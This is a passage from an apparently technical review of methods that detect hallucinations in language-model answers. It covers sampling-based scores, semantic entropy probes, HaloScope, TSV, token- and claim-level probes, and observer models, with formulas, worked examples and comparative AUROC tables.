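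Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, counting an answer as correct if it was close enough to a reference answer. EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.804 and 0.815 on two test sets that supply a passage (CoQA and SQuAD), about six points better than comparing the wording of the sampled answers. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, its AUROC was 0.827, slightly below the 0.836 of perplexity, which needs only one answer. Chen and colleagues explain that TriviaQA answers are mostly one or two words long, so there is little variation in wording for a measure of meaning to correct for. The method also doesn't transfer reliably to other settings. When Park and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.453, which is below chance.

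*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a detector, HIDE, that needs neither training nor repeated sampling. It picks up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the answer, then measures how strongly the two sets of hidden states depend on each other. The measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero for independent quantities. The assumption is that an invented answer is less closely tied to its prompt, so a low score signals a hallucination. On Llama-3.2-3B, HIDE beat EigenScore with five samples on SQuAD, where the errors are departures from a passage (0.776 against 0.653), and on the factual questions of Natural Questions (0.752 against 0.683). It did much worse than EigenScore on TriviaQA (0.584 against 0.761), and short answers may again be the reason. HIDE's formula always gives zero when there is only one keyword on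 each side, so it can't rank one-token answers.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Computing semantic entropy starts with grouping the sampled answers by meaning. A second language model checks whether each answer implies the other, and if the implication runs both ways, the two answers go in the same group. With p_k as the share of answers in group k,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one group because they mean the same thing. If all ten answers fall in that group, the entropy H is 0. If seven answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, H is 0.80. If the answers name ten different cities, H reaches its maximum of 2.30.

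Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a linear probe to predict this number, so that the finished detector doesn't need the ten answers:

1. For each training question, have the model write one answer, always choosing the likeliest next token, and save the hidden state at the end of it.
2. Sample ten more answers to the same question and compute H.
3. Divide the questions into "high" and "low" entropy. The cut-off is the one that keeps each group's values closest to the group's average, measured by squared distance.
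4. Train logistic regression to predict "high" or "low" from the saved hidden state.

For questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, step 3 puts the cut-off between 0.3 and 1.6. None of the steps requires a correct answer, so any collection of suitable questions can be used. The repeated sampling happens only during training. In use, the probe needs only the hidden states from a single answer, or even just from the end of the question, where Kossen and colleagues found it only slightly less accurate at predicting entropy.

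The method depends on two assumptions: that hidden states carry information about entropy, and that answers are wrong more often when entropy is high. The evidence for the first is good. Across models and question sets, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted entropy also fell, although it was trained only on prompts without passages.

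Some of the highest scores may come from a probe simply recognising the type of question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even when it read the earliest layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ has many yes-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

The entropy probe is trained without correctness labels, but it detected factual errors about as well as an ordinary probe trained on them when the test questions came from the same sets as the training questions. Depending on the model, it was between 2.0 points worse and 2.8 points better on average. On question sets that neither probe had seen in training, the entropy probe was better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, and so is easier to read from its hidden states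 than agreement with an outside answer key. They also suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics were difficult in its training set, which helps little on other question sets. Computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers still detected errors better than predicting it with the probe.

### Looking for errors in a pile of unlabelled answers

Entropy and EigenScore compare answers to the same question. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, instead take one answer to each of many questions and look for a pattern in the whole collection:

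1. Save the hidden state fᵢ of each answer's last token, and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Stack the N results into a matrix F and factorise it as F = UΣVᵀ (singular value decomposition). The first few columns of V, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are the directions along which the answers differ most. Each has a singular value σⱼ that measures how much they differ along it.
3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the centre along the first k of these directions:

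ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

4. Treat answers that score above a threshold T as hallucinated and the rest as truthful. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
5. Train a small neural network on the pseudo-labels.

The method assumes that hallucinations are a minority and lie further from the centre than true answers do. An example shows why they must be a minority. If eight true answers are at position 0 on a line and two false ones are at position 5, the average is 1. After centring, the true answers are at −1 and the false ones at 4. Their squares are 1 and 16, so the false answers stand out. But if five answers are true and five false, the average is 2.5 and every answer has the same square, 6.25. If eight are false, the true answers stand out instead, and step 4 mislabels them.

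A majority of false answers is realistic, since Llama-2-7B answered only 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly in Kossen and colleagues' experiment. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the two groups may differ in spread as well as position, so the method may not fail as completely as it does in the example.

With Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on the same answers with their true labels. The subspace seems to contribute to HaloScope's performance, because the classifier did much worse when trained on pseudo-labels from other sources, scoring 0.660 with semantic entropy and 0.691 with a version of CCS. The 2.4-point gap between HaloScope and full labelling is only a rough estimate, because HaloScope's score changed by 2.2 points when Du and colleagues randomly divided the data a second time.

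HaloScope also needs some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. These pairs are a substantial addition to the 512 unlabelled answers used for TruthfulQA. The choice of layer matters a lot, since adding up the scores from all layers instead lowered the AUROC to 0.658. A developer with 100 labels could also train a probe on them directly, so HaloScope should be judged by whether it outperforms such a probe.

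### Letting another model do the labelling

A developer can also keep ordinary supervised training and have a machine supply the labels. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that couldn't be answered from the passage. A second model, Mistral-7B, labelled each answer by whether the passage supported it, which can differ from whether the answer is true. Five classifiers trained on the hidden states with these labels had test AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86. The lowest score came from averaging the hidden states over all layers and tokens, and the highest from a network that first combined the tokens within each layer and then the layers. Once trained, the classifier no longer needs the judge. This method assumes that the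 judge's mistakes are close to random. If Mistral-7B consistently accepts a certain kind of unsupported answer, the classifier learns to accept it too, and a test set with automatic labels won't reveal the problem.

### TSV: a few real labels and many guessed ones

Park and colleagues train TSV, a vector v that they add to a frozen model's hidden states, first on 32 answers with real labels and then with pseudo-labelled answers added. They reason that training a model to predict the next token does not specifically train it to separate true and false answers in its final layer, so they use v to separate them. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, adding v at the ninth of 32 layers worked best.

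**Training on the labelled answers.** Let r be the hidden state of the answer's last token at the final layer, after adding v below, scaled to length 1. TSV compares r with two prototypes, μ_true and μ_false, which are also vectors of length 1 and stand for a typical true and a typical false answer. The probability that the answer belongs to class c is

p(c | r) = exp(κ μ_c · r) / [exp(κ μ_true · r) + exp(κ μ_false · r)]

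with κ = 10. The dot product measures how closely two directions agree. If r has a dot product of 0.3 with the false prototype and 0.1 with the true one, the probability that the answer is false is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.

Training adjusts v to raise the probability of the correct label for each of the 32 answers. After every step, each prototype also moves slightly towards the average r̄_c of its class:

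μ_c ← normalise(0.99 μ_c + 0.01 r̄_c)

**Guessing labels for the rest.** The simplest way to label a new answer would be to give it the class of the nearer prototype. After training on only 32 examples, however, this could put far too many answers in one class. Park and colleagues fix the proportions in advance and look for the cheapest assignment that respects them, a problem known as optimal transport. For M unlabelled answers, they choose a table Q with M rows and two columns to minimise

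−Σ_m Σ_c Q_mc log P_mc − ε H(Q)

P_mc is the current probability that answer m belongs to class c, divided by M. Each row of Q must add up to 1/M, so that every answer counts equally, and each column must add up to that class's share of the 32 labelled answers. The last term, ε = 0.05 times the entropy of Q, allows labels between 0 and 1 and makes the problem quick to solve. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method, solves it by raising the entries of P to the power 1/ε = 20 and then rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both sets of totals are about right. Park and colleagues use three rounds of rescaling.

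Suppose half of the labelled answers are false, and the current model gives four unlabelled answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being false. The nearer-prototype rule would label all four false. The exact optimal-transport solution would assign the label "false" almost entirely to the first two and label the other two "true".

**Filtering by confidence.** Some of these guesses are wrong, so TSV keeps only the 128 answers whose assigned label q agrees best with the current probability p. It uses the cross-entropy, −Σ_c q(c) log p(c), to measure disagreement. The four answers in the example score roughly 0.11, 0.22, 1.20 and 0.92, so the filter tends to remove answers whose label the balancing step reversed. About 95% of the 128 remaining labels were correct on TruthfulQA, and about 89% on TriviaQA. TSV then retrains v on the labelled and pseudo-labelled answers together. To score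 a new answer, it adds v, computes r and reports the probability of the true class.

Park and colleagues compared TSV with other detectors of factual errors on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Labelled answers used in training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | None | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | All | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| TSV | 32 on TruthfulQA, 64 on the others | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
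| TSV | All | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

On every dataset, TSV trained with a few labels scores higher than SAPLMA trained with all the labels, though only by 0.3 points on TriviaQA. TSV with a few labels scores 1.3 to 3.2 points lower than TSV with all the labels.

In addition to the 32 labels, Park and colleagues used another 100 labelled pairs as a validation set to choose the layer and other settings. On TruthfulQA, the comparison is therefore between 132 labels and about 610, or nearly 80% fewer. The result is more impressive on TriviaQA, a much larger dataset, where 164 labels do nearly as well as about 7,500.

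Most of TSV's performance comes from the labelled answers and the vector, not from the pseudo-labels. TSV scored 0.809 on TruthfulQA after the first stage alone. Adding the unlabelled answers raised its score by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 points on NQ Open.

Without the vector v, the same procedure scored about 0.52, close to chance. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the hidden states is critical. That is true of this procedure, but SAPLMA scored 0.782 using the ordinary hidden states, so they already contained the information. The prototypes may partly explain the low score. They start at random and keep 99% of their old value at each update, so after 20 updates about 82% of the random start would remain. A trainable v can move the hidden states towards the prototypes, but without it the classifier compares answers with two directions that are still mostly arbitrary.

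TSV's lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA also depends on the model. It is 13.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.3 points (0.809 against 0.786) on the older Llama-2-7B-chat, the model used in HaloScope's original tests.

Even the "real" labels are approximate. Park and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, count an answer as true if a learned text-similarity score between it and a reference answer exceeds 0.5. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's score on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.842 to 0.751. SAPLMA's fell to 0.707 and HaloScope's to 0.633, so the three methods kept the same order. With Qwen2.5-7B, TSV's score hardly changed (0.873 and 0.872).

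### Where the assumptions break

Semantic entropy and EigenScore miss false answers that a model gives consistently. If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and always answers "Sydney", the semantic entropy is zero and the EigenScore is about as low as it can be, so both methods rate the answer as safe. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same problem, because it learns from "low" labels on such questions.

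Chen and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by changing how the model samples its answers. They suspected that extreme values in the second-to-last layer make a model overconfident, so they capped each number at the top and bottom 0.2% of its recent range. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points. This small gain is an average over all errors, so we can't tell from it how many more confident errors the method caught.

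CCS doesn't rely on disagreement between samples, but it can't catch every confident error. If the model's hidden states represent "Sydney" as the true answer, the probe scores that wrong answer as true and its negation as false. These scores are consistent, so CCS doesn't detect the error. It can help only when the hidden states contain a more accurate answer than the text does.

CCS needs exactly one text in each pair to be true. "Was Napoleon short?" doesn't give such a pair, because the answer depends on the standard of comparison. Longer answers are even harder to pair, since a paragraph with one wrong date has no single natural negation. Burns and colleagues leave anything beyond two-choice questions to future work.

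Even for clear questions, the method works only if the model can judge the statement and does so while reading it. Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear when these conditions hold. If they don't, training may not reveal the problem, because the probe can reach a low loss using any other feature that separates the two texts in each pair. Checking a few dozen answers by hand would expose the failure, but this requires labels.

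**Unlabelled data from another domain.** HaloScope and TSV both learn from unlabelled answers, which should resemble the answers the detector will later judge. Du and colleagues acknowledge that HaloScope works less well when the two differ drastically. It did well in their own test, scoring 0.763 on TruthfulQA with directions found in TriviaQA answers, compared with 0.786 with directions found in TruthfulQA answers. But they still trained the final classifier on TruthfulQA answers, so only the directions came from the other dataset.

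In a harder test, Park and colleagues trained TSV on TruthfulQA and applied it to TriviaQA, where it scored 0.798, 4.2 points below a TSV trained on TriviaQA. They also tested labelled answers with the wrong proportion of errors, which would mislead the optimal-transport step. Reversing the proportions lowered the score by only 2.1 points on TruthfulQA and 3.1 on SciQ. All of these tests use short factual questions, so they involve a much smaller change than, for example, moving from trivia to medical notes.

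## Can it mark the wrong details in a long answer?

A single score is enough for an answer like "Sydney", but long answers contain many facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 64 checkable details (names, dates, figures and so on) in each long answer from Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open models. If 5% of such details were wrong, independently of each other, about 96% of the answers would contain at least one error. A detector that flagged every answer would almost always be right, but the reader wouldn't know which three or so of the 64 details to distrust.

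Combining evidence from the whole answer doesn't show which details are wrong. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compute a set of features for every token and keep each feature's highest value across the answer, so an error anywhere can affect the score. Their detector outperformed probes that read one fixed token by a wider margin on long answers than on short ones, but it gives only one score for the whole answer.

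### Tokens, entities and claims

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is partly wrong, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and her 1911 prize was for chemistry. A detector could score this sentence in units of three sizes.

| Unit | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "19" or "11" | Scores appear as the model writes | Most tokens state no fact by themselves |
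| Entity (a name, place, date, number or citation) | "Warsaw" or "1911" | Clear boundaries in the text | The error may lie in how real entities are combined |
| Claim | "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" | Includes the relation between entities | Another model has to extract and reword the claims |

*HalluEntity* (2025) argues for scoring entities rather than whole sentences or paragraphs, and provides 18,785 labelled entities from biographies written by ChatGPT. A sentence can contain the right date for an event but invented participants, so a single score for the sentence doesn't show which detail is wrong.

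Claims are also harder to define. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and language models listed the individual facts in German administrative documents. Even after several rounds of revisions to the guidelines, agreement varied widely, especially on how finely to divide the text.

### How to label every token

Obeso and colleagues combine two of these units. They label entities and train a probe that scores tokens. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, called LongFact++. The new prompts cover specialised topics (such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA), biographies, research questions that ask for references, and landmark US court cases. Each prompt asks for as many specific details as possible, which gives the model plenty of chances to invent some. The labelling has five steps:

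1. The model under study writes an answer of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, picks out the entities and looks for evidence on each.
3. Claude labels each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Both of the last two count as hallucinations.
4. A program discards any entity that it can't match word for word to the answer, because Claude occasionally annotates text that isn't there.
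5. Each token inside an entity takes that entity's label. All other tokens count as correct.

The study is therefore about factual error, although a true detail that Claude couldn't confirm counts as an error too.

Labelling by hand would be very slow. *MUCH* (2025), which presents a collection of labelled claims, reports that people label about 350 claims an hour. Obeso and colleagues used 8,000 long answers from each of their two main models. At 60 details per answer, labelling them by hand would take nearly 1,400 hours for each model.

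### Training on the highest-scoring token

The linear probe gives every token i an error score pᵢ. It reads a layer 95% of the way through the model, later than the layers that usually work best for scoring whole answers.

The labels are too broad for ordinary training. If Claude marks "born in 2002" as wrong, the error may be entirely in the last token, "02", but the label tells the probe to give "born" and "in" high scores as well. Obeso and colleagues therefore use a loss with two parts:

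L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

BCE(y, p) is the binary cross-entropy loss for predicting p when the label is y, as in ordinary probe training. The first sum covers every token, with weight aᵢ = 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers the marked spans s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is wrong, the four tokens add 6.32 to the first sum before weighting, nearly all from the three harmless ones. They add only 0.11 to the second sum, because it uses only the highest score in the span. If the date is right, the 0.9 adds 2.30 to the second sum, so the probe has to give every token in a correct span a low score to keep that sum small.

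During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The first sum gives the probe steady feedback at the start, and the second then trains it to rely most on the most informative token. At test time, too, an entity's score is the highest score of any token in it.

### What the linear probe catches

The table compares the linear probe with the best of three methods that need no labels: perplexity, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and semantic entropy. All scores are AUROCs.

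| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

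On LongFact with the 70B model, the best alternative is semantic entropy, and the linear probe catches 64.5% of the wrong entities at 10% false positives. (LoRA probes score higher still.)

Semantic entropy may do badly on long text because there are many correct ways to continue it. To score an entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before it and sampled ten continuations. After "Marie Curie was born in", both "Warsaw" and "1867" are correct, but they mean different things, so the entropy can be high even when every continuation is correct. Asking the model directly whether it had made something up also worked much worse on long answers (AUROC 0.58 to 0.68) than on trivia (0.81 to 0.89).

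The probe's advantage is less consistent on short answers. With the 8B model on TriviaQA, next-token entropy, which needs no training, beat the probe. That test is also easier than usual, because it includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

The HealthBench result is more impressive because the probe did as well there as on LongFact without training on any HealthBench answers. The subject was new, but the labels came from the same Claude process, so any patterns in Claude's labelling that the probe had learned would still raise its score.

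MATH was also absent from the training data, and its solutions have no discrete entities to score. Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score in each solution as its overall score. The result suggests that the probe detects more than invented names and dates, but it doesn't show that the probe can find the faulty step.

The long-answer tests are also easier than real use, because they score the probe only on entities that Claude has already picked out, so false alarms on other words don't count. Prasad and colleagues trained one probe to find the entities and another to judge them, using labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. When the system had to find the entities itself, 85% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 56% of the errors. We can't say how much of the difficulty comes from finding the entities,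 because the two results are in different measures and the second test used a further-trained version of the model.

### Why short answers are not enough for training

Trivia questions come with reference answers, so responses to them are much easier to label than long text. Obeso and colleagues tested whether a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B could detect hallucinations in long answers after training only on short trivia answers. At every training set size they tried, these probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

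The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, because the probe's design stayed the same. A plausible reason is that trivia gives the probe examples of one kind of detail in one kind of position, while long answers mix citations, dates, quantities and names in running prose. A detector for long answers therefore probably needs labeled long answers for training.

### How good are the labels?

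Obeso and colleagues had a person look up 50 random entities without seeing Claude's labels. The person's judgments matched 84% of the labels, but the sample was small, so the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%.

They also had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. The labelling process caught 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed the rest because Claude never picked them out, not because Claude labelled them wrongly. Natural errors are probably harder to catch than these planted ones.

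People don't agree perfectly either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), separate sets of human labels agreed on 94% of 50 claims. But those annotators received the relevant passage, while the person checking Claude's labels had to search for evidence, so Claude's errors don't explain all of the ten-point difference.

Other automatic checkers also tend to flag too many claims. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked labels from VeriScore, an automatic claim checker. On the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

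Label noise harms training in two ways. An error that Claude misses is treated as correct text, although the low weight on tokens outside entities limits the harm. When Claude wrongly flags a true detail, the probe learns to mark it as wrong.

Label noise also distorts the test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are wrong, and Claude labels all 200 as wrong but also mislabels a random 15.8% of the 800 correct ones. The test then counts 326 entities as wrong, although 126 of them are correct. Even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.81, because it would score those 126 like the other correct entities.

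The linear probe scored 0.867, higher than this perfect detector. More than a fifth of the entities may be wrong, or Claude may make fewer false flags on ordinary answers. Or the false flags may not be random. Claude was instructed to choose "insufficient information" for obscure details it couldn't confirm, so a probe that partly detects obscurity would agree with those labels even when the details are true. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, the AUROC changed by only about 0.01, but two Claude models with similar instructions could easily share this bias.

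### False relations between real entities

In the Curie sentence, every entity is real and the error is in the combination. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are like this and that their design isn't well suited to them. Claude's instructions do require each entity to be correct in its sentence, so Claude could mark "1911", "Physics", or both. When it can't attribute the error to a single entity, it sometimes marks a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The probe's training data therefore includes some errors of this kind, but their labels are less consistent.

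The design also doesn't target faulty reasoning or text that contradicts a supplied document. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) label reasoning errors without using entities. Four language models mark the wrong fragments of a mathematical solution, and a program combines their marks into a score for each token. The researchers use these scores to fine-tune separate detector models, but a probe could in principle be trained on the same scores.

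### Scoring whole claims

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of relations by scoring claims. GPT-4o-mini splits a long answer into self-contained statements, replaces pronouns with names, and links each statement to the passage it came from. A frozen model then processes each statement separately, and logistic regression or a set of decision trees converts one of the model's hidden states into a probability that the statement is true. The training labels again mark factual errors, and they come from automatic checkers that search Wikipedia or the web.

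The hidden state at the last token of the statement worked best. In validation with Llama-3.1-8B, it gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.55 at the first token, when the model has processed almost none of the statement.

Han and colleagues trained on claims about varied LongFact topics and tested on biographies. The AUROC rose from 0.726 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights to 0.758 for one with 405 billion. The gain is small for a model 135 times larger, and part of it may come from the larger training set, which had 4,469 claims instead of 1,531. Training on biographies and testing on the varied topics lowered the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.750 to 0.711, perhaps because biographies contain a narrower range of claims.

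They also report that the scores are well calibrated for most models. Their evidence is that accuracy rises when they keep only the highest-scoring claims, which tests ranking rather than calibration.

These AUROCs are well below the 0.867 for entities, but that doesn't show that claims are a worse unit. The biographies were a new domain for the claim probes, which also had much smaller training sets, and the answers stopped at 512 tokens.

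The main drawback of scoring claims is that a helper model has to split the text before the probe can start, and a badly split claim gets a meaningless score. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a study of token-level detection, leaves claim-level probes out of its comparison because a single score per claim doesn't map onto individual tokens. Han and colleagues do colour the passage behind each claim, but every word in it gets the same colour, so "Marie Curie" would look as doubtful as "1911".

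*Enoki* (2026) describes a detector that uses the text instead of hidden states. It divides the answer into units that express facts but stay aligned with the answer's words. The detector's best version had an AUROC of 0.80 on HalluEntity, compared with 0.78 for prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors. Hidden-state probes might benefit from similar units.

### Would a non-linear probe do better?

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They trained both kinds of probe on the LongFact annotations from Obeso and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-7B as the frozen model.

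| Test set | Linear, AUROC | Network, AUROC | Linear, recall at 10% false positives | Network, recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact++ | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The network looks better than the linear probe in every comparison except AUROC on HealthBench. However, one of several reasons to doubt these numbers is that the published accuracy column matches the AUROC column to four decimal places in all eight rows. Accuracy and AUROC are different quantities, so at least one column is almost certainly wrong.

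Liang and Wang's simple baselines are also suspiciously weak. Perplexity and entropy have AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.51, while Obeso and colleagues got 0.64 to 0.94 from them on the same kinds of text with other models. Liang and Wang score individual tokens instead of whole entities, which may account for some of the difference. But an AUROC of 0.30 is so far below chance that reversing the scores would give a fairly useful detector, with an AUROC of 0.70.

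It also isn't clear that the model was frozen throughout. The training loss includes a penalty for changing the model's output, which would always be zero if the model were frozen. Removing the penalty should then have no effect, but Liang and Wang report that it lowered the AUROC by 0.023.

The choice of loss may matter more than the choice of classifier. Removing the focal loss, which concentrates training on the examples the probe gets wrong, lowered the AUROC by 0.37, about seven times the gap between the network and the linear probe on LongFact. For whole answers, Aiersilan found almost no difference between the two kinds of probe, and this study isn't strong enough evidence that the choice matters more for tokens. Even if its results are right, the network catches only 1.3 percentage points more of the errors on LongFact than the linear probe does at a 10% false positive rate.

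## Can a frozen model check text it did not write?

Most of SAPLMA's training sentences came from tables, not from the models that read them. The same approach works with any text, whether it comes from a person, a website or another language model. A developer runs an open model over the finished answer and probes the resulting hidden states. A model used this way is called an observer model, and it generates no text itself.

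Using a separate frozen model to check text is most useful when a closed model wrote it, because customers can't read a closed model's hidden states. The frozen model needs only one finished answer, while repeated sampling needs several. It also doesn't rely on the writing model's stated confidence, which, as Li and colleagues note, helps only if it tracks accuracy. It may keep working when a company switches to a different writing model, whereas a probe trained on the writing model's own hidden states would need retraining.

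A frozen model that checks another model's text (the observer) can't measure the writer's uncertainty. Suppose a closed model assigns similar probabilities to "Sydney" and "Canberra" and outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Its hidden states may show that the choice was close, but the sentence doesn't. The observer's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it processes. They may reflect facts from its training, the low probability it assigns to a word, a conflict with a document in the prompt, or a style of writing that tends to accompany errors.

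In *Mycelium*, a review of detectors and their test sets, Belikova and Rykov (2026) class hidden-state probes as transferable to a separate model, and probes that predict semantic entropy as only partly transferable. They class perplexity and semantic entropy as not transferable because these need the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. They also argue that researchers should always report the use of a substitute model, since it changes the signal the detector uses.

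An observer can compare a claim with what it learned in training, which tests factual truth, or compare an answer with a supplied document, which tests faithfulness to that source.

### Checking claims from memory

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods for scoring the truth of a single self-contained claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without a search engine, the original question or the surrounding text. They used nine sets of claims. People wrote some of the claims, and the rest came from templates or language models.

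Their own method, INTRA, has four steps:

1. At each layer, take a weighted average of the hidden states of the claim's tokens. Token i gets the weight exp(θ · hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ · hₖ), where θ is a trained vector.
2. Apply a linear probe to each layer's average to get a probability that the claim is true.
3. Put the probabilities from different layers on a common scale.
4. Combine them in a weighted sum, using only the middle third of the layers.

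The first step lets the probe give more weight to informative tokens. If θ · h is 2 for one token of a four-token claim and 0 for the others, that token gets 71% of the weight.

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the probes on one set of claims, made from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about subjects of varying fame. The table shows the average AUROC over all nine test sets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-4-mini |
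|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the observer assigns to the claim | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 |
| SAPLMA | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 |
| Asking the observer, with worked examples | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| Asking the observer, with web search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 |

Ministral and Phi-4-mini wrote none of the claims, so their scores directly measure how well a model can check text it did not write. These scores are well above chance but lower than most probe scores on a model's own answers. INTRA matches web search only when it uses Llama. With the other two models, search scores 0.05 to 0.07 higher but takes about 20 times as much computing time. INTRA's lead over simply asking the model is also very small for those two, and its average includes a test set of the same kind as its training data.

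The observer's knowledge limits how well it can check text. GPT-4.1, a much larger closed model, averaged 0.840 when Vazhentsev and colleagues asked it directly without search. Observers also did poorly on human-written claims in other languages. In the five languages with enough examples to analyse, the best method for each language scored only between 0.59 (Portuguese) and 0.71 (Romanian).

Obeso and colleagues tested whether probes can check entities in long answers that another model wrote. For each of five models, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, they trained a probe on that model's own answers and then used it to judge the other four models' answers. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model judging its own text. If a probe mainly detected uncertainty present only in the writing model's hidden states, its AUROC should fall much more than this when a different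 model writes the answer.

Larger observers detected hallucinations better regardless of which model wrote the text, and all the observers did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large writer may state correct facts that a small observer never learned, so the observer can't tell them from made-up ones. This fits the idea that the observer compares the text with its own knowledge. However, larger observers had probes with more trained parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

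The probes behind this result used LoRA, so the observers were not strictly frozen, and linear probes might transfer less well. All five models answered the same kinds of prompts, and the same Claude process labelled their answers, so a probe that had learned which kinds of detail Claude tends to reject would also transfer from one model's answers to another's.

The labelled data also transfers between models. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers, so a developer can reuse the costly labels.

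### Checking an answer against a document

Many systems give a language model retrieved passages to answer from. An observer that checks such an answer does not need to have learned the facts in training, because the evidence is in its input.

In an early version of this check, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (*A Single Direction of Truth*, 2025) ran a frozen Gemma-2 model over a source text and a continuation, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop to detect errors in the continuation. On news articles, the probe's F1 was 0.97 to 0.99. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of errors caught.) The errors were artificial, since GPT-4.1 had written them on request, and measures of word overlap alone came within about 15 points of the probe's F1.

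A harder test used short stories whose last sentence either fitted the rest or contradicted it, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. The F1 was 0.75, and the largest model reached 0.84. If half the endings were contradictions, flagging every ending would give an F1 of about 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

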